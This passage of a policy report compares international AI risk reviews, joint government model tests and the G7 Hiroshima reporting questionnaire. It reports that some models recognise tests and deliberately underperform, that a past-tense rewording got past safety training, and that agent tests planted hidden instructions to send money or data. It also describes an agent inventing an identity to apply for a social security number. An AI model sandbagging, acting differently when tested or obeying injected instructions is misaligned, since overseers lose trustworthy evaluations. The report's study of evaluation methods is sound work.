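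The drawback of this independence is that a minister can nominate an adviser, praise the report and still reject any finding in it. A disclaimer at the front says that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The report also contains no policy recommendations.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of their report for the second edition, partly to leave the broader questions to the UN. The first edition, in January 2025, had included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second concentrates on what they call emerging risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It sorts these into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of human control) and effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs. The new scope is closer to the G7 ministers' examples of risk from May 2026, and further from the OECD's list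 of harms that are already happening.

### The evaluation gap

The most important findings for comparing risk assessments are about the tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that the results of tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice.

Some tests don't measure what they are meant to. In a multiple-choice exam, for example, a model may find the right answer by a shortcut and get a score that overstates its ability.

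Other tests may be sound and still miss the harm. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks. If the pharmacy chain from the earlier example picked a chatbot by benchmark score and then asked the supplier for a friendlier tone, it might make the product more dangerous without seeing any change in the scores.

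Finally, testers can't think of everything. Researchers have got past models' safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Models that can tell when they are being tested make these problems worse. Bengio and colleagues found that this had become more common since the first edition, and that some models had deliberately underperformed in experiments. Testers can add questions to a test that seems too short, but that won't help if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues caution, however, that behaviour seen in experiments may not carry over to ordinary use.

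The results of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make, and which tools the model can use. Two institutes could therefore report different results for the same model because they organised the work differently, and anyone comparing their reports would need these details. A red team that finds nothing hasn't shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or limited access.

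The later steps of an assessment are no firmer. Aviation and nuclear power have explicit numerical limits on risk, but AI developers' safety frameworks typically don't. There is also no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That was probably sensible, but the companies acted without an estimate of how likely the harm was.

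Policy specialists have taken up the finding. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that the gap must be closed promptly. Agreement that the tests are inadequate doesn't give G7 officials a better test, but it is useful in their talks because it gives them a reason not to treat two test scores as comparable risk assessments.

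### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 through resolution 79/325 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. The Panel's preliminary report (2026) lists members from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each. Every other G7 country has one, and so do Russia and Iran. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the Panel.

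Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government, so the presence of two Americans doesn't show that the US government supports the Panel. Funding is a better sign of support, and it came from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from a private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund.

The EU also backed the Panel publicly. In its statement *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), delivered in Geneva, the Commission official Roberto Viola argued that political debate was outpacing the evidence. He said governments were making decisions, or failing to make them, on the basis of projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. He called it "critical" that the Panel could work free of outside influence.

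The General Assembly restricted the Panel to non-military matters, which excludes autonomous weapons. The Panel reads the restriction as also excluding chemical and biological misuse to the extent that it concerns the military. The remit is otherwise very broad, and the report covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights, education and child safety.

The Panel first met in March 2026 and finished the report about three months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Members had full discretion over the content. No member had to endorse every point, but the report needed broad agreement. Ressa told reporters that the Panel had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). In its account of its work,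 the Panel doesn't mention a round of outside review like the Safety Report's, but says that wider consultation with external experts will follow.

The Panel reached much the same conclusions about testing as the Safety Report. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, many tests are now too easy to distinguish good models from better ones, and some models recognise when they are being tested. The Panel was blunter about who controls the evidence. Companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share. The Panel wrote that without independent assessment like that in the drug and aircraft industries, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

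It also argued that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, and not just the model. One of its examples is a machine translation in Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A British test of a medical chatbot could therefore be correct for Britain but dangerously misleading in Eritrea. Whether countries can compare their results depends on the language and setting of a test as well as its method. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to examine frontier models themselves.

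The agreement between the two reviews is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and two more members of the Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The Panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the one about developer goodwill. Still, the agreement shows that 40 people from 37 countries, including some whose governments are bitter rivals, were broadly willing to put their names to these conclusions.

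The speed of the Panel's work shows in places. The Panel states that deception by AI models is "increasingly observed in practice", but that passage cites only a 2024 survey. The Safety Report separates experiments from real use more carefully when it discusses similar behaviour. The Panel also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. This may well be right, but the conclusion is convenient for the Panel, which is itself a UN body with a mandate to inform policy without prescribing it.

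### The Geneva dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. The Dialogue is open to all UN members and to companies, researchers and civil society groups.

The Panel's report came out on 1 July and went to all 193 member states. According to Mila, its co-chairs presented it as a common baseline that any government could draw on, not just the few whose countries develop AI. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). He argued that delay in agreeing on common rules would leave governments and the public with less influence over how AI turns out.

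Delegations had five days to read the report before the meeting, which gave small foreign ministries very little time to find someone who could judge it. The EU said in Geneva that the findings had already made an important contribution. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, helped to run the Dialogue and were less satisfied. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they wrote that 170 countries had come together and found some common ground, but that scientists and diplomats were working on separate tracks, "with no structured way to talk to one another". They want a formal channel from the Panel into the negotiations before the Dialogue meets again.

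Their complaint is fairly persuasive because they have an interest in presenting Geneva as a success. It also suggests that the Panel has achieved only a modest amount so far. Governments had the same document, but they did not have to respond to it or say which findings they accepted.

### Approval line by line

The usual model for a scientific review that governments have to respond to is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Its authors write long reports, and experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, while the authors make sure the wording stays consistent with the full report.

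| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair leads the writing team; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints the members | Governments and other organisations nominate authors; the IPCC's elected scientific leadership selects them |
| What they study | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, outside the military domain | Climate change, its effects and possible responses |
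| Who comments on the draft | Governments' advisers, senior researchers, companies, civil society | The members themselves, with wider consultation to follow | Outside experts and governments |
| Whether governments can change the text | No | No | Yes, in the summary, within what the science supports |

Line-by-line approval makes a finding much harder for governments to disown. A government that has accepted a sentence on rising temperatures can't easily dismiss it as one scientist's opinion at the next negotiation. Neither AI review has this advantage. The American government did not nominate an adviser to the Safety Report, and it could ignore the document without contradicting anything it had approved.

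The procedure also allows any delegation to withhold agreement. If government delegates reviewed the UN Panel's report in the same way, the United States might object to the sentence on developer goodwill, and China to a passage on how state control of the media may shape models' outputs. The authors could defend the substance, but some sentences would probably be weakened or removed. One refusal blocked the G7's joint text in October, and a UN procedure would involve far more countries.

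An IPCC assessment cycle takes roughly five to seven years, whereas the UN Panel produced its report in about three months. Most of the IPCC cycle goes on writing and reviewing very large reports, and the line-by-line approval meetings usually last only a week or two. But the need for approval also affects the writing and review, because authors who expect 190 or so governments to question a sentence have to document it more thoroughly.

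A review cycle of several years is too long for findings about what current AI models can do, but it might suit findings that change slowly, such as why tests fail to predict behaviour. Governments could approve a short statement of the slower-changing findings and leave the rest to the experts. The G7 talks would then have a scientific text that members had accepted, although the United States would have to be willing to take part.

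### A yearly review of a technology that changes monthly

Even a yearly report may be too slow. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the next Safety Report appears in February 2027, a year after the last, fourteen months will have passed since the last edition's evidence cut-off. If the trend continues, the half hour will by then have grown to between two and nearly six hours. Some of an edition's statements about capabilities would then be badly out of date for most of the time it is current.

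In October 2025, Bengio introduced the first of a series of Key Updates, shorter reports published between full editions. In the foreword to that update, titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), he acknowledged that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, since significant changes could occur within months and sometimes weeks. The first update covered new capabilities and their implications for several critical risks. A second, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management.

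The UN Panel plans something similar. It can issue thematic briefs besides its annual report, and has mentioned subjects including the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. Its next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

Short updates answer part of the objection, because they can correct a figure or report a new capability without waiting for a 30-country review. But publishing faster doesn't shorten the research itself, and studies of how people use or misuse a model can't start until people have the model. Both reviews call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may choose the wrong measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for firm evidence.

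The objection also applies to some findings more than others. The Safety Report's figure of at least 700 million weekly users of AI was out of date by July, when the UN Panel counted more than a billion, but little depended on that figure. Its findings on the evaluation gap held up much better, as the Panel described the same weaknesses five months later, when the models were more capable. Findings about method matter most to officials who want to make risk assessments comparable, and these are the findings that a yearly review can keep up with.

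### What a review can tell a regulator

In the pharmacy example, a review would have helped with the first step, identifying what could go wrong. The chain's managers would have learned that chatbots sometimes give unsafe medical advice, even when they score well on benchmarks. They might have decided to test the chatbot in every language their customers speak. But no review could have supplied the rate of five dangerous answers in 1,000, because that rate depended on one chatbot and one set of questions.

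Experts can likewise agree that AI might help someone make a biological weapon and still not know how much a particular frontier model helps. The Panel found that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but it listed the extent of the risk among the questions on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

Scientific agreement also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues explain why the risk thresholds that ministers wanted at Seoul are hard to set, particularly for risks that affect society widely, but choosing a threshold still means deciding how much danger the public should bear.

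## Joint tests of AI models by government institutes

Since 2024, AI institutes in several countries have run some of their model tests jointly. These exercises are the closest thing to an experiment on whether the institutes' results are comparable.

### The Network

The institutes work together through the Network, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, the other two G7 states, take part only through the EU. China, India and Brazil are not members.

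At the launch, the members announced a joint statement on risk assessments of advanced AI, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute. Their focus has since narrowed. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members confirmed a new mandate and a new name that drops "safety" and adds "measurement", according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

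Britain coordinates the Network in 2026. In its February 2026 post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described the Network's new focus as the science that underpins evaluation. The American aims are more political. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US institute takes part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The Network's narrow technical mandate probably makes it easier for the United States to stay in it while refusing the high-level group that France proposed.

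The members have published three rounds of joint tests. The last had two separate strands.

| | Pilot | Languages | Agents: leaks and fraud | Agents: hacking skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Who ran the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran one language each | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | UK, EU, Australia |
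| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | One closed and one open, unnamed | Two open, unnamed |
| Languages | 14 on one benchmark | 10 | 9 | Not varied |
| Test items | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | 119 tasks, ten attempts at each |
| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | One AI grader, checked by people | Two AI graders and people | Whether the agent solved the task |

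Every member except the United States took part in the 2025 rounds.

### How far apart two scores can be by chance

Suppose two institutes test the same model, each with 100 questions drawn from the same large pool, and the model scores 80% in the first test and 88% in the second (invented figures). The model looks better in the second test, perhaps only because that institute drew easier questions.

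The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one draw of questions to the next. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is 4.0 percentage points for the first institute and about 3.2 for the second. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 5.2 points. At the usual 95% level, a gap has to exceed 1.96 times that, roughly 10 points, before anyone should look for a cause, so the 8-point gap is within the range expected from chance. If each institute had asked 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 1.6 points, and the same gap would be far too large to attribute to chance.

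If both institutes used the same 100 questions, they can learn more by comparing the answers one at a time than by comparing total scores. For example, the model might score 80% at the first institute and 88% at the second because it failed eight questions at the first that it passed at the second, and none the other way round. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all eight would go the same way less than 1% of the time, so the institutes probably did something differently. But the same scores could also come from 24 disagreements, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 15% of the time. The institutes need the full records to distinguish the two cases.

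### The pilot of 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024, and their technical experts met weekly. The institutes chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and easy public benchmarks because they wanted to learn about the testing process. The results are in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

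One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school-level maths problems. The model at first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The three teams used very similar methods. They all showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean examples were identical.

The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on the length of the model's output. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the debugging. The remaining gap between Britain and the United States was 1.6 points. If the margins they published (0.6 and 0.5 points) are standard errors, the gap is about twice the standard error of the difference, on the edge of what chance would explain.

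The gaps were wider on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to check whether a model invents answers. The score combines how many of the model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States'. This time the teams had varied their prompts on purpose. The Americans wrote detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step and spent time improving the prompt. The British and Singaporeans gave basic instructions, the British with no examples and the Singaporeans with four.

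None of the three scores is wrong. The British figure is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American figure is closer to what the model can do. But if the three governments had agreed to act on any model that scored above 80, only one of them would have acted.

The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, so part of the gap may come from the test. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

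### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next round, which tested whether a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it helping with harmful requests, work as well in Telugu or Kiswahili as in English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first described the round in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account.

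The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. They translated these into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 translated prompts, though some languages got only part of the set. A response was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

On average, 85.1% of responses were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. Vij and colleagues did not say which model was which. The models mostly did slightly worse in other languages than in English. The safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in some other languages. A government therefore can't estimate the result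 for its own language by subtracting a fixed amount from the English one.

The scores also depended on who graded the responses. A third AI model graded every response, then people checked its grades and made the final decision. The AI grader and the people disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Japan's institute published a breakdown of 400 responses from one of the models. People judged 81 of them unacceptable, but the AI grader caught only 41 of those. The share of acceptable responses was therefore about 90% according to the AI grader and 80% according to people. This gap is larger than the one in the invented example, and the choice of questions can't explain it, because both graded the same responses.

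The AI grader's most common mistake was to accept a response that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model listed the practical requirements and recommended consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the response because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the test.

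Human graders also disagreed with each other. The models gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright enforcement, but only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues found that most differences between English and other languages came from what the models wrote, not from the graders' subjectivity. Japan's institute noted that the human graders could see the AI grader's verdict while they worked. If that influenced them, the real disagreement between human graders and the AI grader may be larger than the published figures.

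Translation also caused problems. Machine translation into Cantonese often slipped into Mandarin, and English names in translated prompts produced an unnatural mix of languages. For one set of Japanese prompts, 62% of the outputs were in English. In some cases, safeguards may look weaker than they are because the question was badly translated or the model barely understands the language.

### Agents

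The next round tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which agents worked with simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger, and the agent passed by ignoring it. The rest were harmless but vague or carelessly worded. For example, a user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

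The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%, well below the scores for chatbots in the previous round. The pass rate mixes safety with competence, so a low score does not necessarily mean that an agent did anything dangerous. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each type of task.

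The larger model's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. With 156 tasks per language and pass rates near 46%, a difference between two languages must be about 11 percentage points to exceed chance, by the same calculation as in the invented example. The gap between the best and worst languages is therefore probably real, but the order of the languages in between means little, especially because the institutes used only one run per language.

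AI graders did worse with agents than with chatbots. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some agents started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. People counted that as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some AI graders passed it. The AI graders were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter than people in Mandarin, so institutes can't correct the error by lowering every score.

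The institutes also had to translate parts of the software that the agents used. Sometimes they translated a name in the task but not in the tool, and the tool stopped working. Agents sometimes recognised that they were being tested, as both scientific reviews warn. One agent invented an identity, applied for an American social security number and called what it was doing an "exercise".

Britain led the strand on hacking skills. It ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office, whose role the European Commission noted in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They used 40 tasks from a hard benchmark called Cybench and 79 from an easier one called Intercode. The American institute did not take part, but it had written the version of Cybench they used.

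The three institutes changed one setting at a time to see which ones mattered. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the prompt had no significant effect, which is surprising after the pilot, though they tried only a couple of changes. Removing one of the agent's tools also had no significant effect. More randomness in the output made one model worse and left the other unaffected. On the hard benchmark, one model used up its whole text allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling the allowance hardly helped.

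The exercise also showed that a single attempt gives a tester little information. Of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, and the other model had similarly mixed results on 39. The uncertainty in the scores fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, but the fraud strand had used only one attempt per task.

The institutes found by running the tests in the pilot which small settings change the result, and only some do. Nobody has shown that the same settings would matter for other models.

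### The Network's guidance

In February 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published eight areas of consensus, including that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. In July, alongside a meeting in Seoul, the network published its first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading.

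According to the members, anyone who compares models should always score the answers in the same way, but whether to use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to that model, because a poor prompt hides what the model can do. This distinction would have helped in the pilot, where the American and British scores on the reading test measured different things. A report that states its purpose makes such a difference clear.

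Evaluators who adapt their prompts can mislead themselves by settling on instructions that suit only the questions they practised on. The members therefore recommend keeping the practice questions separate from those used for the final score. They suggest starting with 70–80% of the questions for practice and 20–30% for the final test, but call this a rule of thumb and add that the absolute number of practice questions usually matters more. In the agent round, this split would have made the final score less precise, leaving between 31 and 47 of the 156 tasks and a standard error of about 7 to 9 points.

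They also ask evaluators to check AI graders against human judgment, report the uncertainty in each score, and keep full logs of the model and the grader. Evaluators should also record which company hosted the model, because the same model can perform quite differently on different services.

Much of this builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft that was open for public comment until the end of March 2026. A common method is easier to agree on when it starts from one country's draft than when it is written from scratch, and using an American draft gives the United States a reason to stay involved.

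However, the guidance leaves out most of the tests that bear on severe risks. It does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards, what a model tends to do without being asked, or whether a model helps people do something they couldn't do with an internet search. It covers agents only briefly and does not explain how to interpret results. In February the members had listed as an open question whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how what they measure could lead to real harm. An evaluation is only one part of a risk assessment, and it is hard to use in one without a risk model.

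According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will next work on testing guidance, particularly for agents. They do not appear to have published a new joint test since July 2025. The models tested in the first two rounds are now old, so the lasting results are those about testing methods.

### Who can test unreleased models

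Almost all the models in these exercises were open, meaning anyone can download them. The most capable models are usually closed, and a government that wants to act before their release needs to test them while only the developer has them. Such testing generally requires the developer's consent.

The American and British institutes got access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) counted their joint test of an Anthropic model among the first real signs of collaboration between institutes. According to NIST, they then tested OpenAI's o1 for a limited period and gave the company their findings before the model's release on 5 December 2024.

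These tests showed that two governments could examine a model before its public release. But they add little evidence on whether different institutes' results are comparable, because the two institutes ran "separate but complementary" tests on o1. Dividing the work lets the institutes test more in a short time, but it means that no second institute checks for mistakes like the one in Singapore's first maths score.

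Hersey already doubted that the cooperation would last. Britain seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to hand over models, and the future of the American institute was uncertain. The American institute survived under its new name and still works with the British institute on methods. The Network's guidance cites their joint paper on analysing test logs. It is harder to tell from the outside whether they still test unreleased models together.

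The dispute over Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 showed how quickly access can be lost. The company had given organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos so that they could look for weaknesses in their own computer systems, and the EU was seeking access to study the model. President Trump then ordered the company to block foreign nationals, which put all of this in doubt within a day.

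At the G7 summit in Évian, representatives of several countries talked to American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about the "trusted partners" scheme for wider access to US AI models. The talks took place on the sidelines of the opening dinner, according to unnamed diplomats quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The White House confirmed only that it had "an open line of communication" with its allies.

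Even that access might not be enough for a risk assessment. A bank can look for holes in its own software with a working model, but an institute assessing how dangerous the model could be may also need a version without safeguards, detailed records of what the model did, and time to test it before release. So a country could become a trusted partner and still be unable to check an American assessment. Access that depends on one government's permission is also a weak basis for a shared method, because the permission can end between tests.

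### Agreements between two countries

Britain has meanwhile made agreements with individual governments. It renewed its partnership with Canada on 13 October 2026, a week before the G7 ministers discussed the French proposal. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) lists regular exchanges on the capabilities of frontier models, new risks and evaluation methods. The two countries will also share information through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", referring to the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

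Those channels could carry findings that nobody would publish, such as which safeguards fail and how. France, Germany, Italy and Japan, more than half of the G7's states, are outside the alliance and would not see these findings. The wording on joint tests is weaker. The two governments say only that they are "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), signed on 12 November, covers computing, defence and research as well as AI security. The ministers committed to explore closer work between UK AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, including sharing good practice in testing and knowledge of advanced models' risks. Norway is not a member of the Network, in which UK AISI is one of the most active institutes. The statement creates no legal obligations and depends on each side's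 available resources.

### Small or wide

There is a good case for keeping joint testing small and technical. Three experienced institutes needed shared code and weekly meetings to reconcile their scores on school maths, and each additional member adds more settings to check. Some results are also dangerous to share. The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, but it would withhold details such as test questions on biological weapons and successful ways round a model's safeguards. Developers are presumably also more willing to share an unreleased model with two institutes than with ten.

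There is also a political reason for the Network not to decide which models are safe enough to release. If it did, the American institute might have to leave, and the Network would lose much of its expertise and the member with the closest relationship to the main developers.

The case for including more countries rests mainly on what the institutes found in 2025. A Japanese speaker noticed failures that an AI grader missed, and Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud for the agent round. People outside the Network's member countries also use these models, in languages the Network has not tested. Vij and colleagues named the small pool of graders as a limitation, and more countries would supply more graders.

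In the pilot, errors came to light because three teams had made different choices. If a few institutes share the same software, graders and assumptions, their scores may agree but still be wrong.

The arguments for secrecy apply mostly to unreleased models and to tests of a model's weapons and hacking skills. They are much weaker for a test of whether a public chatbot leaks personal data in Telugu. The Network could open that kind of work to any government that can provide competent graders, and leave the sensitive tests to pairs of institutes with secure channels. The Paris Call makes a similar division by promising to publish only "non-sensitive" findings in a standard format. But most governments would still have to take the most serious results on trust.

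## Company reports in a common format

Developers know far more about their systems than the AI institutes that test them, so the G7 has asked developers to describe in writing how they manage risk. They do this mainly by answering the Hiroshima reporting framework's voluntary questionnaire.

### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. By December, the digital ministers had adopted guiding principles for everyone involved in advanced AI and a more detailed code of conduct for developers. The code is voluntary and lists 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and authenticating AI-generated content.

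According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), G7 members meeting in Trento in March 2024 committed to developing ways to monitor whether companies apply the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and opened the reporting framework to everyone eligible in February 2025.

The original version had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying and evaluating risks, managing risks and securing information, documenting AI systems publicly, governing the organisation and handling incidents, authenticating content, funding safety research, and advancing wider human interests. An organisation can take part if it develops or deploys advanced AI and is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The location requirement appears to exclude companies based in China.

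Japan has also gathered support outside the G7 through the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments. It had 69 countries and the EU as members in August 2026, according to 春夏冬, and a parallel Partners Community had 52 companies and other organisations by October. Joining the Friends Group does not oblige a government to make its companies report, and the first 24 reports came from only eight countries.

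### What the OECD checks

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation submitting a report is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the answers in full on its AI policy website, under the organisation's name.

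Suppose the pharmacy chain from the earlier example filled in the first section of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. The three questions below are paraphrased from the framework, and the answers are invented.

| Question | The chain's answer | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| How do you define or classify AI risks? | "We rate risks as low, moderate or high." | What "moderate" means |
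| How do you test whether a system is ready to leave development? | "We put medical questions to the chatbot before launch." | The number of questions, and the five dangerous answers in 1,000 |
| Do you use incident reports to help identify risks? | "Yes." | Whose reports, and what the chain changed because of them |

All three answers could be true and would pass the OECD's checks, but nobody could work out from them that the chain expected 73 dangerous cases a year, or that it had decided to tolerate only one.

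The OECD states that publishing a report doesn't mean it endorses the organisation or certifies that it complies with the code. It can remove an organisation that hasn't reported for more than a year, has given inaccurate information, or has acted contrary to its own report. The last ground could be powerful, but OECD staff don't check the substance of reports, so someone else would probably have to find the contradiction and tell them.

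### What changed in version 2.0

Most questions in the first version called for free text. In version 2.0, which the OECD launched on 28 May 2026, several questions combine tick boxes with space for a description. Model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI can each focus on the questions relevant to them. The OECD (2026) also added material on AI agents and linked the questionnaire to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, so organisations can cite tools they use.

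The main purpose of the boxes was to attract smaller firms, but they also make answers easier to count. The OECD kept the seven sections but changed some of the questions within them, so a reader who wants to know whether a company improved between 2025 and 2026 has to check that both answers respond to the same question.

### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November. Infosys, an Indian IT company, had become the 25th organisation to report by February 2026, according to the ministry's slides. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted under version 2.0 between June and September 2026. Adding the 25 and the 31 could count some organisations twice, because organisations are expected to report every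 year.

The second round was quicker than the first, but fewer organisations reported than had promised to. More than 50 had pledged to report when the OECD launched version 2.0, so at least 20 of them had not done so by the end of September. The OECD had asked organisations to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis, but it now says that reports submitted by 15 January 2027 will count.

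Among the large developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported in 2025. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI were not among the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues listed. Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere have since pledged to use version 2.0, but Meta, xAI and Anthropic are not on the list of pledges.

Nine of those 24 organisations were Japanese and seven American. None came from Britain, France or Italy, although all three governments had helped create the process. The French presidency seems to have increased French interest, because the pledges include many French organisations, among them the Paris transport operator RATP. Japan's participation has not grown. 春夏冬 counted seven Japanese companies among the first 19 reports and seven among the 31.

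### What the answers contain

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed the first 20 reports. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing (red-teaming) and AI tools that help explain how a model behaves.

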